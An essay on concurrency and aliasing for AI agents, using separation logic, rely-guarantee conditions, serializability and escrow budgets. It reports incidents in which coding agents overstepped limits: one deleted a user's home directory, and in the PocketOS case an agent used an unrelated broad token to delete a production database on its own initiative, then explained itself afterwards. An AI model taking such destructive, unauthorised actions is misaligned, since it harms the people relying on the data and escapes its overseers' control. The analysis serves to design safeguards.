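$$t \mapsto_1 100 \;\longrightarrow\; t \mapsto_1 50 \;\longrightarrow\; t \mapsto_{1/2} 50 \;*\; t \mapsto_{1/2} 50.$$

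The support agent now has a half share with the value 50. It never held a share with the wrong number, so its answer about the order of 60 could not have been wrong for that reason. However, a reader that never returns its share blocks every later change. Bornat and colleagues also describe a counting version, in which one holder hands out read permissions and tracks how many have not been returned.

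Half shares bring back part of the alias problem. The statement $x \mapsto_{1/2} 1 * y \mapsto_{1/2} 1$ is true of two half-owned cells, but also of one fully owned cell with two names, because the halves add up to 1. This ambiguity is harmless for reading. Before writing through x, a program must hold all of x's cell. If anybody still holds a share of y's cell, x and y must be different cells, because the shares of a single cell can't add up to more than 1. The belief about y therefore survives the write.

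O'Hearn's concurrent separation logic applies this kind of reasoning to programs that run at the same time. But aliases can cause errors even when an agent works alone, and the names it uses are harder to compare than memory addresses.

### Links, identifiers and paraphrases

Web servers often keep each release of a site in its own directory, along with a symbolic link named `current`, a file that redirects to the directory of the release in use. If an agent reads `current/config` and later edits `releases/42/config`, it may be editing the same file it read. In that case, the agent's own edit makes its earlier observation stale, even though no other process changed anything.

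The link also illustrates the side condition. When somebody redirects `current` to release 43, no configuration file changes, but everything the agent remembers about `current/config` now refers to a different file. An agent can guard against both mistakes by using the operating system to look up the real path behind a name. It has to repeat the lookup whenever the link may have changed.

Some files seem to have been lost because the meaning of a name could change. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, whom Willison (2026) quotes, investigated a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common case, the model was working in the coding agent Codex with full access and no sandbox. It tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that normally gives the path of the user's personal directory, as a temporary directory, and then deleted the personal directory by mistake.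 Sottiaux doesn't give the exact sequence of commands, but a plan to delete `$HOME` is safe only while the name refers to the temporary directory, and a list of files alone would not show whether it does.

Cloud services can deliberately give different objects the same name. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes how a hosting company separates staging, a copy of a system for testing, from production, the live system that customers use. A database can have the same network name in both, and a request using that name reaches the database in the environment it came from, so programmers can use the same code in both places. But if an agent stores the note "postgres.railway.internal contains only test data", the note is true in staging and dangerously false in production, so it needs to include the environment.

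Memory notes have no addresses to compare. An agent may write one note saying that orders of 100 or more ship free, and another a week later saying that customers pay postage on orders below 100. Both are about the same threshold. If the agent corrects only the first note, it may load the outdated second one next time. This is the opposite of the problem with two names for one memory cell, where a write through one name also changes the value read through the other. The operating system can tell whether two paths lead to the same file, but finding two notes about the same fact requires judging what they mean, and that judgment can be wrong.

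It is hard to say how often agents make alias mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems across 13 agent frameworks, and concludes that agents have too little information about the effects of their actions and too little control over them. Aliases are one reason an agent may lack that information.

### The PocketOS deletion

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on a Railway storage volume. Much of the public information about the case comes from three sources with different knowledge and interests.

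PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database* quotes him as saying that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it met a credential that did not match. It decided by itself to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which took nine seconds. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* adds that, according to Crane, the agent found the access token, the secret string that authorised the request, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

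The claim about what the agent assumed comes from the explanation it gave when Crane asked for one. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only", and that it had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments or read Railway's documentation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that explains itself afterwards produces a plausible account from the record of the session, and that account may not match what led to the command.

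Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms what the company could see in its own systems: the request was properly authenticated, it deleted a production volume, and the token covered everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's set-up process made the broad one the easiest to create. Crane had reported that the backups were deleted too, but Abdelwahab writes that they only appeared to be unavailable and that Railway recovered the data. The company has since changed its interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours.

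None of the three establishes whether one identifier covered both environments. This was possible on Railway. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and its delete command applies to the volume. In *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a thread on Railway's user forum, mattijsdp quotes a rule that a volume created without a specified environment goes to all environments. But according to Railway's guide to staging, a duplicated environment gets its own volumes. The agent may instead have mistaken the production volume's identifier for the staging volume's.

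In both cases, the agent was using "the staging volume" as a second name for something that also held production data. In the notation of separation logic, its plan assumed

$$\text{staging volume} \mapsto \text{test data} \;*\; \text{production volume} \mapsto \text{customer data}.$$

If the two names had referred to separate resources, the frame rule would have justified the conclusion that deleting one left the other intact. The inference was valid, but nobody had established its premise, the separation that $*$ asserts.

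The deletion would have happened even if the agent had been running alone, so this was not a concurrency failure. None of the accounts mentions another process changing the volume while the agent worked. Rereading the identifier just before the command would not have helped unless the agent had also checked which environment it belonged to.

The token was a separate failure. In separation logic, the statement that allows a program to change a cell also identifies the cell and its contents, so the permission always comes with that information. At PocketOS, the token made the agent technically able to delete any volume in the account, regardless of what it knew about them. A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion despite the agent's mistaken belief. Asking for Crane's approval might not have stopped it, if the request had repeated the agent's description of the target.

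### When nobody knows the footprint

The frame rule's conclusion is reliable only if the initial claim about the command is correct. The footprint is obvious for a single write to memory, but much less obvious for a tool that starts a program or sends a request to a cloud service.

O'Connor and colleagues describe how the programming language Cogent handles this by allowing only one live reference to each changeable value. Cogent programs can also call C functions, but Cogent's compiler guarantees nothing about them, so someone has to prove that each function leaves unchanged every cell it neither receives nor returns. They call this condition inertia. An agent's tools are like those C functions, except that usually nobody has proved that they meet this condition.

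Language models can help write the missing claims. In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) had models propose conditions for C++ functions, then tested each proposal by running the function on many generated inputs. One model produced conditions that passed the tests for 554 of 651 functions in a widely used library. Only 65 of the 554 used separation logic's operators, so most did not state which cells had to be separate. Testing can also show that a condition is wrong but can't prove that it is right. These functions came with source code and existing tests, which an agent calling somebody else's cloud service doesn't have.

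Lyu and colleagues concluded that their system, CoAgent, could not work out a footprint from a tool call. A command that updates a Kubernetes deployment causes the cluster's own control programs to make further changes, and a general program doesn't divide into reads and writes as neatly as a database query. Monitoring web traffic doesn't solve this either. They cite measurements from S-Bus, a system that uses agents' web requests to reconstruct what the agents have read. In a set of coding tasks, 74% of the reads did not show up in those requests.

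CoAgent requires whoever creates a tool to declare which objects the tool reads and writes. It arranges these objects in a tree. Some are things the system already names, such as files and directories. Others are abstract, such as a whole cluster, which an agent may reason about although no single file or record represents it. An object enters the tree when a tool call first mentions it and keeps the same identity for the rest of the session. Two calls conflict if one writes an object that the other reads or writes.

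Agent A's plan depended on its list of faulty deployments being complete, but if the listing tool declares only the deployments it returned, B's new canary conflicts with nothing that A has read. Declaring the whole group as an abstract object makes the creation of a canary anywhere in the group conflict with A's listing.

Agents in CoAgent fill in named slots in a prepared form instead of sending their own commands, and CoAgent builds the request from the identifiers in those slots. When an agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it asks the ToolSmith, a separate agent that can read the system but not change it. The ToolSmith examines the requested command, marks what it reads and writes, adds any missing objects to the tree and returns a restricted tool.

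Lyu and colleagues tried this on 71 tasks on a live cluster. The ToolSmith started with no tools and built 25, about half of them within the first 13 tasks. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that could type any command. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the tools acting as a checklist of things to look at. The comparison shows that restricted tools need not make an agent less capable, but it doesn't measure how often the declared footprints were complete.

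CoAgent's guarantee assumes that each tool's declarations correctly identify the objects it reads and writes. The slots ensure that a request names the objects its tool declared, but they cannot limit what a server does after receiving the request. The tree does not remove aliases automatically. If a tool's author enters a symbolic link and the file it points to as two objects, CoAgent will not detect a conflict between an agent that reads one and an agent that writes the other.

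CoAgent looks for conflicts between agents, so it would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which was acting alone. A rule against deleting anything in production could use the same declarations, but it would have blocked the delete request only if the delete tool's author had made the tool look up which environments the volume belonged to. The agent said it had skipped that check.

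## What can an agent safely assume while others are acting?

CoAgent treats any write to an object that another agent has read as a conflict, although many such writes don't affect what that agent concluded. Suppose an agent may merge a code change once at least five reviewers have approved it, and it sees five approvals. If a sixth reviewer then approves, the count changes, but the agent can still merge.

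Interference occurs when another process changes state that the agent's reasoning or plan depends on. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, when they needed to prove that programs running in parallel were correct. They identify the statements a process depends on, then check which changes could make those statements false.

### The interference test

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, split such a proof into two steps. The first step proves each process correct as if it ran alone, and writes down what has to be true before and after each of its commands. The second step takes every command with which another process could change a variable, and checks that it leaves all of those statements true. For a statement $P$ and another process's command $T$, the check is

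$$\{P \land pre(T)\}\; T \;\{P\},$$

where $pre(T)$ is what the other process's proof establishes just before $T$ runs. For example, the statement $x \geq y$ survives a command that adds 1 to $x$, but $x = y$ does not.

A failed check doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. Owicki and Gries give the example of a variable $x$ that starts at 0, with one process adding 1 to it and another adding 2, each in an atomic step. A proof of the first process alone would have $x = 0$ before its addition and $x = 1$ after it, and the second process can falsify both. But the proof claims more than it needs. With weaker statements, every check succeeds:

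- The first process has "$x$ is 0 or 2" before its addition and "$x$ is 1 or 3" after it.
- The second has "$x$ is 0 or 1" before its addition and "$x$ is 2 or 3" after it.

When both have finished, both final statements are true, so $x$ must be 3. The proof depends on each addition being atomic. Two agents that read $x$ with one tool call and write it with another could both read 0, and $x$ would end up as 1 or 2.

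Another of their examples is closer to what agents do. Two processes look for the first positive number in a list, one at the even positions and the other at the odd ones. Each keeps a marker at the earliest positive number it has found, and stops when it reaches the earlier of the two markers. Either process may move its marker at any time, but only to an earlier position, so once a process has stopped, no later move can make that decision wrong. Neither process has to wait for the other.

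The number of checks grows quickly as agents are added. Five agents with ten statements and ten writes each need 2,000 checks, and a sixth adds another 1,000.

### Rely and guarantee conditions

Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected that this test comes too late because it needs the finished processes. By then, people may have built a lot of work on an assumption that the test shows to be wrong. The problem is worse for agents based on language models, because the model chooses each command as it goes, so there is no finished list of commands to check.

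Jones's remedy was to state the permitted interference in advance. Each process gets a rely condition $R$, which describes the changes it assumes others may make, and a guarantee condition $G$, which limits the changes it makes itself. Both are sets of pairs $(s, s')$, where $s$ is the state before a change and $s'$ the state after it. The processes fit together if

$$G_j \subseteq R_i \quad \text{for all } i \neq j,$$

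so that every change one process may make is a change the others allow for. Whoever designs process $i$ can then work from $R_i$ without seeing the other processes' code.

A statement $P$ is stable under $R$ if every allowed change from a state where it holds leads to a state where it holds:

$$stable(P, R) \iff \forall s, s'\; \big(P(s) \land R(s,s') \rightarrow P(s')\big).$$

Suppose an agent reads that a counter is 5, and other processes may only increase it. "The counter is at least 5" is stable, because no increase can make it false. "The counter is 5" and "the counter is at most 10" are also true when the agent reads the counter, but they aren't stable, because allowed increases can make them false.

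This weakening can be done mechanically by taking the states in which the original statement is true and adding every state that others can reach from them by any number of allowed changes. From "the counter is 5" this gives 5, 6, 7 and so on, or "at least 5", which is the strongest stable statement that follows from the original. *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain* (Tobler and Smith, 2026) automates a version of this step for small programs, though the result is sometimes weaker than necessary.

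The same method works on the cases from earlier sections, though what remains is not always useful.

| What the agent read | What others may do | Not stable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter is 5 | increase it | it is exactly 5 | it is at least 5 |
| Orders of 100 or more ship free | lower the threshold | an order of 60 does not ship free | an order of 120 ships free |
| geo has the bad image | replace the bad image with the good one | geo has the bad image | geo has the bad image or the good one |
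| At 9:00 the owner approved the deletion | withdraw the approval | the agent may delete the table | the owner approved the deletion at 9:00 |

The shop agent could safely have used its old copy of the file to tell a customer that an order of 120 ships free. It needed to reread the file only before saying that an order of 60 does not. In the canary case, weakening the claim leaves nothing that agent B could use, because B had to choose one image.

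The last row shows why permissions are harder to handle than counters. If the owner can withdraw the approval at any time, the only statement that stays true is that the approval existed at some past time, and an approval that existed at 9:00 doesn't entitle the agent to delete anything at 9:35. No weaker version of "the agent may delete the table" would be enough. Either the owner gives up the right to withdraw the approval for a while, or something has to check it at the moment of deletion.

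### An invariant for a shared resource

A rely condition allows for changes at any moment. The separation logic of the last section prevents them altogether, by giving one part of a program sole ownership of a cell. The concurrent separation logic that O'Hearn published in 2007 combines private ownership with sharing. Each process owns its private cells, while shared cells belong to a resource, which only one process can enter at a time. The resource has an invariant $I$, a condition on shared state that must hold after every completed change. In a simplified form, the rule for entering resource $r$ and running command $C$ is

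$$\frac{\{P * I\}\;C\;\{Q * I\}}{\{P\}\;\textbf{with } r \textbf{ do } C\;\{Q\}}$$

When a process enters, it gains ownership of the shared cells and may assume $I$. It can break $I$ while inside, but it must restore $I$ before it leaves and gives up the cells.

Suppose a cell $b$ holds a budget, with the invariant that $b$ contains some number $n \geq 0$. An agent enters, reads 100 and leaves. When it enters again to subtract 60, under the rule it can assume only that $n \geq 0$, because others may have spent money in between. The proof fails because this assumption doesn't imply that $n - 60 \geq 0$. If the agent checks the balance and subtracts 60 during a single visit, the proof succeeds.

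Lamport, who developed a method similar to Owicki and Gries's, later decided that one invariant for the whole system was a better basis for a proof than separate statements attached to each process. In a comment on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport wrote that "Owicki and Gries and I just messed things up". A single invariant is also easier to state for agents, because it doesn't require anyone to know what each agent is thinking between its commands. It doesn't specify how much the agents have to wait for each other to preserve it.

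### Which invariants need coordination?

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, gave an exact test for when transactions (groups of operations that belong together) can run without coordination. A transaction runs without coordination if its progress never depends on what other transactions are doing at the time. In their model, each transaction works on its own copy of part of the database, and the system later merges the copies. An agent that works from what it has read is in much the same position as a transaction working on its copy.

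Let $D_i$ and $D_j$ be two states that grew out of the same earlier state, through transactions and merges that never broke the invariant $I$. Let $D_i \sqcup D_j$ be the result of merging them. A set of transactions is invariant confluent with respect to $I$ if

$$I(D_i \sqcup D_j) \text{ is true for every such pair } D_i, D_j.$$

Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can preserve an invariant without coordination, while still answering every request and eventually bringing all copies into agreement, if and only if the transactions pass this test. The "only if" part holds because a server cut off from the others can't detect whether they have just made a conflicting change, so it has to wait, refuse the request or risk breaking the invariant.

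What an agent can safely assume depends on the operation as much as on the invariant. Suppose every employee in a payroll database needs a unique number. If one person adds Stan as number 5 in one copy of the database while another adds Mary as number 5 in a second copy, both copies are valid until merging them produces a duplicate. If the database may choose the numbers, each server can assign them from its own range without coordination. People can also add employees to existing departments without coordination, but they can't safely delete a department that way, because somebody may be adding an employee to it. Deleting the department along with all its employees is safe without coordination.

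The canary run fails the test for the invariant that a canary has the same image as its service. In A's version of the cluster, geo has the good image and there is no canary. In B's version, geo and geo-canary both have the bad image. Each version satisfies the invariant, but combining them violates it because geo has the good image and geo-canary has the bad one.

Using this test can avoid much of the waiting that serializability causes by ordering all conflicting reads and writes. On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesaler's orders, Bailis and colleagues found that ten of the twelve required invariants needed no coordination. The other two require order numbers to be consecutive. Their prototype coordinated those numbers within single servers, and on 200 servers it processed new orders about 25 times as fast as earlier systems had.

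They warn that the test protects only the invariants somebody has written down, so they recommend serializable transactions when the list is incomplete. They also warn that guaranteeing that every read returns the latest value always requires coordination. An agent that can't contact the other processes may therefore hold a true belief, but no design can guarantee that the belief is current.

### Two agents and one budget

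Bailis and colleagues use bank withdrawals as the standard example of operations that need coordination. An agent's budget works the same way. Agents A and B share a budget of 100, and each wants to buy something for 60. The invariant is that their total spending must not exceed 100.

| Step | Each agent checks, then pays | Each agent reserves, then pays |
|---|---|---|
| A prepares | reads that 100 is left | gets a share of 60, which leaves 40 |
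| B prepares | reads that 100 is left | asks for 60, and the budget service refuses |
| A pays | 60 spent | 60 spent from A's share |
| B pays | 120 spent | B has no share and cannot pay |

In the middle column, both readings were correct and each purchase alone was within the budget. A needed at least 60 to be left, but B's permitted spending could make that false. If A had read that only 40 was left, and nobody could add money, the conclusion that there was too little would have stayed true, and A could have given up the purchase without checking again.

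In the right-hand column, the budget service compares the request with what is left and subtracts it in one atomic step. Without that, A and B could both see 100 and both receive a share of 60. Let $u$ be the unreserved money, $r_A$ and $r_B$ the agents' shares, and $p$ the amount already paid. Every step moves money from one of these to another, so

$$u + r_A + r_B + p = 100.$$

No step may make any of them negative, so $p$ can't exceed 100. Each agent can check its own purchases without asking the other. "A's share is at least 60" is also stable while A is deciding what to buy, because B can't take anything out of A's share. A can therefore rely on the money being there, as well as having permission to spend it.

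Database researchers call this method escrow, and *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) credits it to O'Neil in 1986. One version, the Bounded Counter, divides the right to subtract from a number among servers. In an example from *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015), a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights, each to subtract 1. If one server starts with all 30, gives away 20 and uses 5, it can subtract up to 5 more without contacting the others.

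However, dividing a budget into shares can prevent an agent from making a purchase that the whole budget would cover. If A and B each start with a share of 50, neither can spend 60 until the other transfers part of its share, which requires them to be in contact. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that this can't be avoided, because if groups of agents lose contact and can all still spend the same unreserved money, they may spend it twice.

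Zhu and Wang also show that reserving shares isn't enough when messages get lost. Suppose A has its share of 60 and sends a payment, but the reply never arrives. After a while the controlling program assumes A has crashed and returns the 60 to the budget. B reserves and spends it, and then A's payment goes through. The agents have spent 120, although every reservation was correct.

The protocol therefore keeps the money reserved while the outcome is uncertain. It releases the money only when an authenticated record shows that the payment failed, no matter how much time has passed. If no such record appears, the system writes the money off. The paper also addresses a form of the alias problem. When two branches of a task return results to the same agent, both may include a reference to the same 60, and the agent must not count it as 120.

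The protocol kept spending within the budget in every test, both in model checkers, which explore the possible orders of events in small cases, and when two real processes were crashed at awkward moments. The guarantee depends on every payment going through a gateway that enforces these rules. An agent with a company card number in its context could bypass the gateway.

### Certificates and contracts for agents

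Some researchers want agents to supply machine-checked evidence that an action is safe. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a design in which the model only proposes actions. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program tests the precondition before running the action.

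Koomullil includes rely-guarantee rules for tool calls that run in parallel, but only as a specification. Each branch would declare which outside changes it tolerates and what it guarantees to the other branches. The part that Koomullil has compiled and checked in Lean covers a single sequence of actions. It requires the state before each action to equal the state after the previous one, which assumes that nothing else changes the state between actions.

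The experiment also involved one agent at a time. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into the work of an agent that used GPT-5. The certificate program blocked 12 of them, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden patterns, and neither blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions. Of the six unsafe operations that the program let through, five were deletions within a permitted limit of five, so it applied its rules correctly. The sixth got through because nobody had written the relevant condition for the command that moves files. The numbers are small, and they measure how complete the written conditions were, so they provide no evidence about interference.

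*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by making the agent prove that each tool call respects a contract. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and is the agent's only connection to the outside world. Before each call, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

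The proof has to cover every response that the contract's description of the tool allows, including effects the agent can't see. The description therefore serves as a rely condition. If it states that a booking never costs more than the amount in the request, the agent can prove that it will stay within the budget. If a hotel then adds an unlisted fee, the agent can exceed the budget despite a valid proof, because the proof's premise was false.

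Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout for any agent, even a malicious one, provided assumptions like this one are true. They develop the method for one agent under one contract. Spending under two such contracts, each with a limit of 2,000 euros, could still overdraw a family account containing 3,000 euros unless the family had set aside separate money for each.

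Like the budget service, *Bounded Agents* depends on an atomic step. The system tracks what an agent has done and spent in a session, and its guarantee about combined actions assumes that it decides on requests one at a time (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*).

### What if the others don't keep to it?

The main objection is that a rely condition holds only if other processes respect it. Within a single program, the same team usually writes all the processes and can prove that each keeps its guarantee. On a company's servers, an agent works alongside administrators, other people's scripts and agents from other suppliers. The people responsible may never have heard of the condition, and if one administrator resets the counter to zero, "at least 5" becomes false.

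One option is to work out the rely condition from what the other processes can do. Tobler and Smith derive it from the code. In their example, one thread (a process within a program) can change a variable $x$ only while another variable $z$ is 1. Their analysis detects this and concludes that the thread can't change $x$ while $z$ is 0. But the analysis needs the code of every thread, and an agent's code doesn't determine which commands its model will output. The agent's tools are a better guide to what it can do. If the only tool that affects the counter adds 1 to it, the agent can't lower the counter, whatever its model outputs.

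That reply works only if something prevents the agents from reaching the counter any other way. Jones notes that even a program running alone depends on the operating system to keep other programs from changing its variables. Nobody regards this as a promise that might be broken, because the operating system enforces it. A database can protect a counter in the same way by rejecting any change that lowers it, including one from a script nobody knew about. An instruction in the other agents' prompts to "only increase the counter" is much weaker, since a model can overlook it and an ordinary script never reads it.

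Enforcing an assumption in the database means trusting whoever controls the database's rules, and that person can usually switch them off. A monitor can detect a broken condition while the agent is running, though perhaps only after the agent has acted on it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each assumption, which doesn't make the assumption true but does give anyone harmed somebody to hold responsible.

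Some state can be changed by parties that nobody can restrict on the agent's behalf. For example, a supplier can change the price on its own website at any moment, so an accurate rely condition has to allow every price. If the agent reads a price of 40 at noon, the only stable statement it can make about the price is that it was 40 at noon. If it needs to know what it will pay at five o'clock, it has to ask the supplier for a quote that stays valid until then, because the price could still change after the agent rereads the page at one.

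## Do database locks and transactions work for AI agents?

A database lock prevents other processes from changing a record until the process holding the lock releases it. Databases can also let any process change the record and reject work that was based on an outdated read. Engineers designed both methods for programs that finish in a fraction of a second, but an agent may think for ten minutes between reading a record and changing it.

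### What serializability guarantees

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, treat a transaction as a function from one state of the database to another. Transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that run at the same time are serializable if some ordering $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $n$ gives

$$d_{final} = T_{\pi(n)} \circ \dots \circ T_{\pi(1)}(d_{initial}).$$

This equation is the serial-order test that the canary run failed. Three transactions can run in six orders, and a run passes if it matches any one of them.

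Serializability lets programmers work separately. Each programmer checks only that a transaction leaves the data valid when it runs alone. Every serial order of those transactions then keeps the data valid, and so does every serializable run, so nobody has to examine how the steps interleave. Kung and Robinson add that no weaker rule is safe in general if the system has no information about what the data means. A system with that information can safely allow more interleavings, as Bailis and colleagues did with the payroll database.

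*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) has a good small example. Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call, and then take one off. Suppose that agent A handles Alice's request to leave and agent B handles Bob's:

1. A reads the rota and sees Alice and Bob.
2. B reads the rota and sees Alice and Bob.
3. A takes Alice off call.
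4. B takes Bob off call.

Now nobody is on call. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have found only one doctor on call and changed nothing, so the run is not serializable.

### Five methods on the same rota

Two-phase locking makes a transaction wait before it can do harm:

1. Before reading an object, the transaction takes a shared lock, which other readers can hold at the same time. Before writing, it takes an exclusive lock, which rules out every other lock on that object.
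2. If somebody else holds a conflicting lock, the transaction waits.
3. Once it has released any lock, it takes no new ones. Usually it keeps them all until it commits, in case it has to undo its work.

Both agents take shared locks on both doctors' rows in the rota. A then can't get an exclusive lock on Alice's row, and B can't get one on Bob's, so each waits for the other. The database resolves this deadlock by aborting one agent's transaction, say B's, and restarting it. B now sees that only Bob is on call and leaves the rota unchanged.

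Kung and Robinson's alternative, optimistic concurrency control, uses no locks. In the read phase, a transaction reads freely but writes only to private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks whether other transactions have interfered. If they haven't, the write phase puts the private copies in place of the shared objects. Otherwise, the transaction starts again. Each transaction gets a number at the end of its read phase, and transaction $j$ passes if at least one of these conditions holds for every transaction $i$ with a lower number:

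- $i$ finished writing before $j$ started reading.
- $i$ wrote nothing that $j$ read, and finished writing before $j$ started writing.
- $i$ wrote nothing that $j$ read or wrote, and finished reading before $j$ did.

On the rota, A passes and changes Alice's row. B has read that row, so B fails and starts again.

Snapshot isolation checks less. A transaction reads from a snapshot, the committed state of the database when the transaction started. When it tries to commit, the database aborts it if another transaction has, since that snapshot, committed a write to an object it also wrote. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* calls this rule "first-committer-wins". Readers never have to wait, but the rule ignores what a transaction has read. A and B write different rows, so both commit and the hospital has no doctor on call.

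Database researchers call this failure write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) writes its general form as

$$r_1[x]\;\; r_2[y]\;\; w_1[y]\;\; w_2[x]\;\; c_1\;\; c_2,$$

where $r$, $w$ and $c$ stand for read, write and commit, and the subscript is the transaction. The canary run fits this pattern, with the list of deployments as $x$ and geo's image as $y$.

Snapshot isolation is still used despite write skew, and it is the only isolation level that Amazon's database Aurora DSQL supports. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), reads far outnumber writes, so it is better to abort a transaction only when two writes conflict, and customers can design their tables so that conflicting decisions write to the same row. For the rota, that row could hold the number of doctors on call, which both agents would have to change.

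A version-checked write protects a single object. The store returns a version number with every read, and the writer sends that number back with the new contents. In one atomic step, the store compares it with the current version number and accepts the write only if they match. This prevents a lost update, in which a writer overwrites a change it hasn't read. It also detects a value that has changed and changed back, because the version number only increases. It doesn't help with the rota, because each agent writes a row that no one else has changed.

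A lease is a lock that expires, so that a crashed holder can't block everyone forever. The danger is a holder that is only slow. Fencing tokens deal with this case:

1. A gets a lease on the whole rota, with token 33.
2. A's model is still thinking when the lease expires. B gets a new lease with token 34, then reads and changes the rota.
3. A sends its change with token 33. The store has already seen 34, so it refuses.

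The comparison and the write have to be one atomic step, unlike the Enactor's check in the AWS outage.

These methods also affect permissions differently. In the example where an agent deleted the orders table after the owner had withdrawn approval, suppose the approval is a record in the same database and the agent's whole job is one transaction.

| Method | Two doctors ask to leave | The owner withdraws the approval |
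|---|---|---|
| Two-phase locking | one stays on call | the owner has to wait until the agent has deleted the table |
| Optimistic control | one stays on call | the agent fails validation and the table survives |
| Snapshot isolation | nobody is on call | the agent deletes the table |
| Version-checked writes | nobody is on call | the agent deletes the table |
| Lease with fencing tokens | one stays on call, if the lease covers the whole rota | the agent deletes the table, if the lease covers only the table |

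Under two-phase locking, the agent's belief that it has approval stays true only because the lock stops the owner from withdrawing that approval.

### What changes when the program is an agent

The first difference is how long transactions take. Yang and colleagues point out that a lock held while a model reasons blocks other processes for that long, and an optimistic abort throws away minutes of paid inference. Kung and Robinson had already encountered a smaller version of this problem. Their system keeps records of only a limited number of recent writes, so a transaction with a very long read phase can fail simply because the records it needs are gone. If a transaction keeps failing, they suggest rerunning it while no other transaction can commit, which amounts to locking the whole database against writes. They could assume that long transactions were rare, but nearly every agent transaction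 is long.

Agents also read widely. Kung and Robinson's case for optimism is that if two processes each use one of $n$ objects at random, they collide only about once in $n$ transactions. Now take a project with 100 files, and an agent that has read 30 of them before another agent changes three at random. The chance that the change misses everything the first agent read is

$$\frac{70}{100} \cdot \frac{69}{99} \cdot \frac{68}{98} \approx 0.34.$$

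After three such changes, the agent would have about a 0.04 probability of avoiding a restart. Many of those restarts would be unnecessary, because an agent doesn't always rely on a file it has read.

Cursor, whose coding agent was involved in the PocketOS deletion, tried both locks and optimistic control with many agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

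Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, where a write fails if the state has changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy for that, so optimistic concurrency control may not have caused it. Some of the trouble with locks came from relying on the model to manage them. A database takes and releases locks automatically, so a program can't forget to, but automatic locks would still have left the agents waiting.

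Aborting an agent is harder than aborting a transaction. A database discards the transaction's private copies and runs the same code again. An agent's context still contains the old readings and whatever the model concluded from them, so the software has to remove that text or warn the model about it. Some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone. The software can hold back an email until validation succeeds, but if the agent needs a reply to continue, the email has to go out before validation.

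It is also hard to know what to lock. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, point out that agents discover the resources they need as they work and can conflict over prompts, memories and tool budgets as well as data.

A lock doesn't establish who has the right to a resource either. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 60 tasks that each clashed with something a healthy running task depended on, such as a file or a network port. With an ordinary lock on each resource, the models' actions broke the running task in 83% and 92% of cases, the same rates as with no protection, because the lock only determined which request went first. LeaseGuard instead records which task holds each resource and checks whether that task is healthy. In the main test, no running task was broken by an unauthorized action. But a healthy task lost its protection if it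 failed to renew its lease on the resource. A model can't call a tool halfway through generating a step, so the software around it has to renew the lease.

### Khan's four anomalies

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) adapts database theory to these conditions. Agents share memory cells and a registry of available tools. In each operation, the agent reads some cells and the registry, the model generates a plan, and then the agent's writes commit in one atomic step. Generation can take any length of time. External effects such as emails and payments happen one after another during the operation, outside the atomic step.

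Khan defines four anomalies and arranges them in levels, each of which rules out one more.

| Level | Also rules out | Example | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | | |
| 1 | stale generation | an agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June | lock what the agent reads, or check it again at commit |
| 2 | causal cascade | an agent's result survives after a supervisor retracts the plan it followed | record whose writes each operation read, and abort everything that depended on a retracted one |
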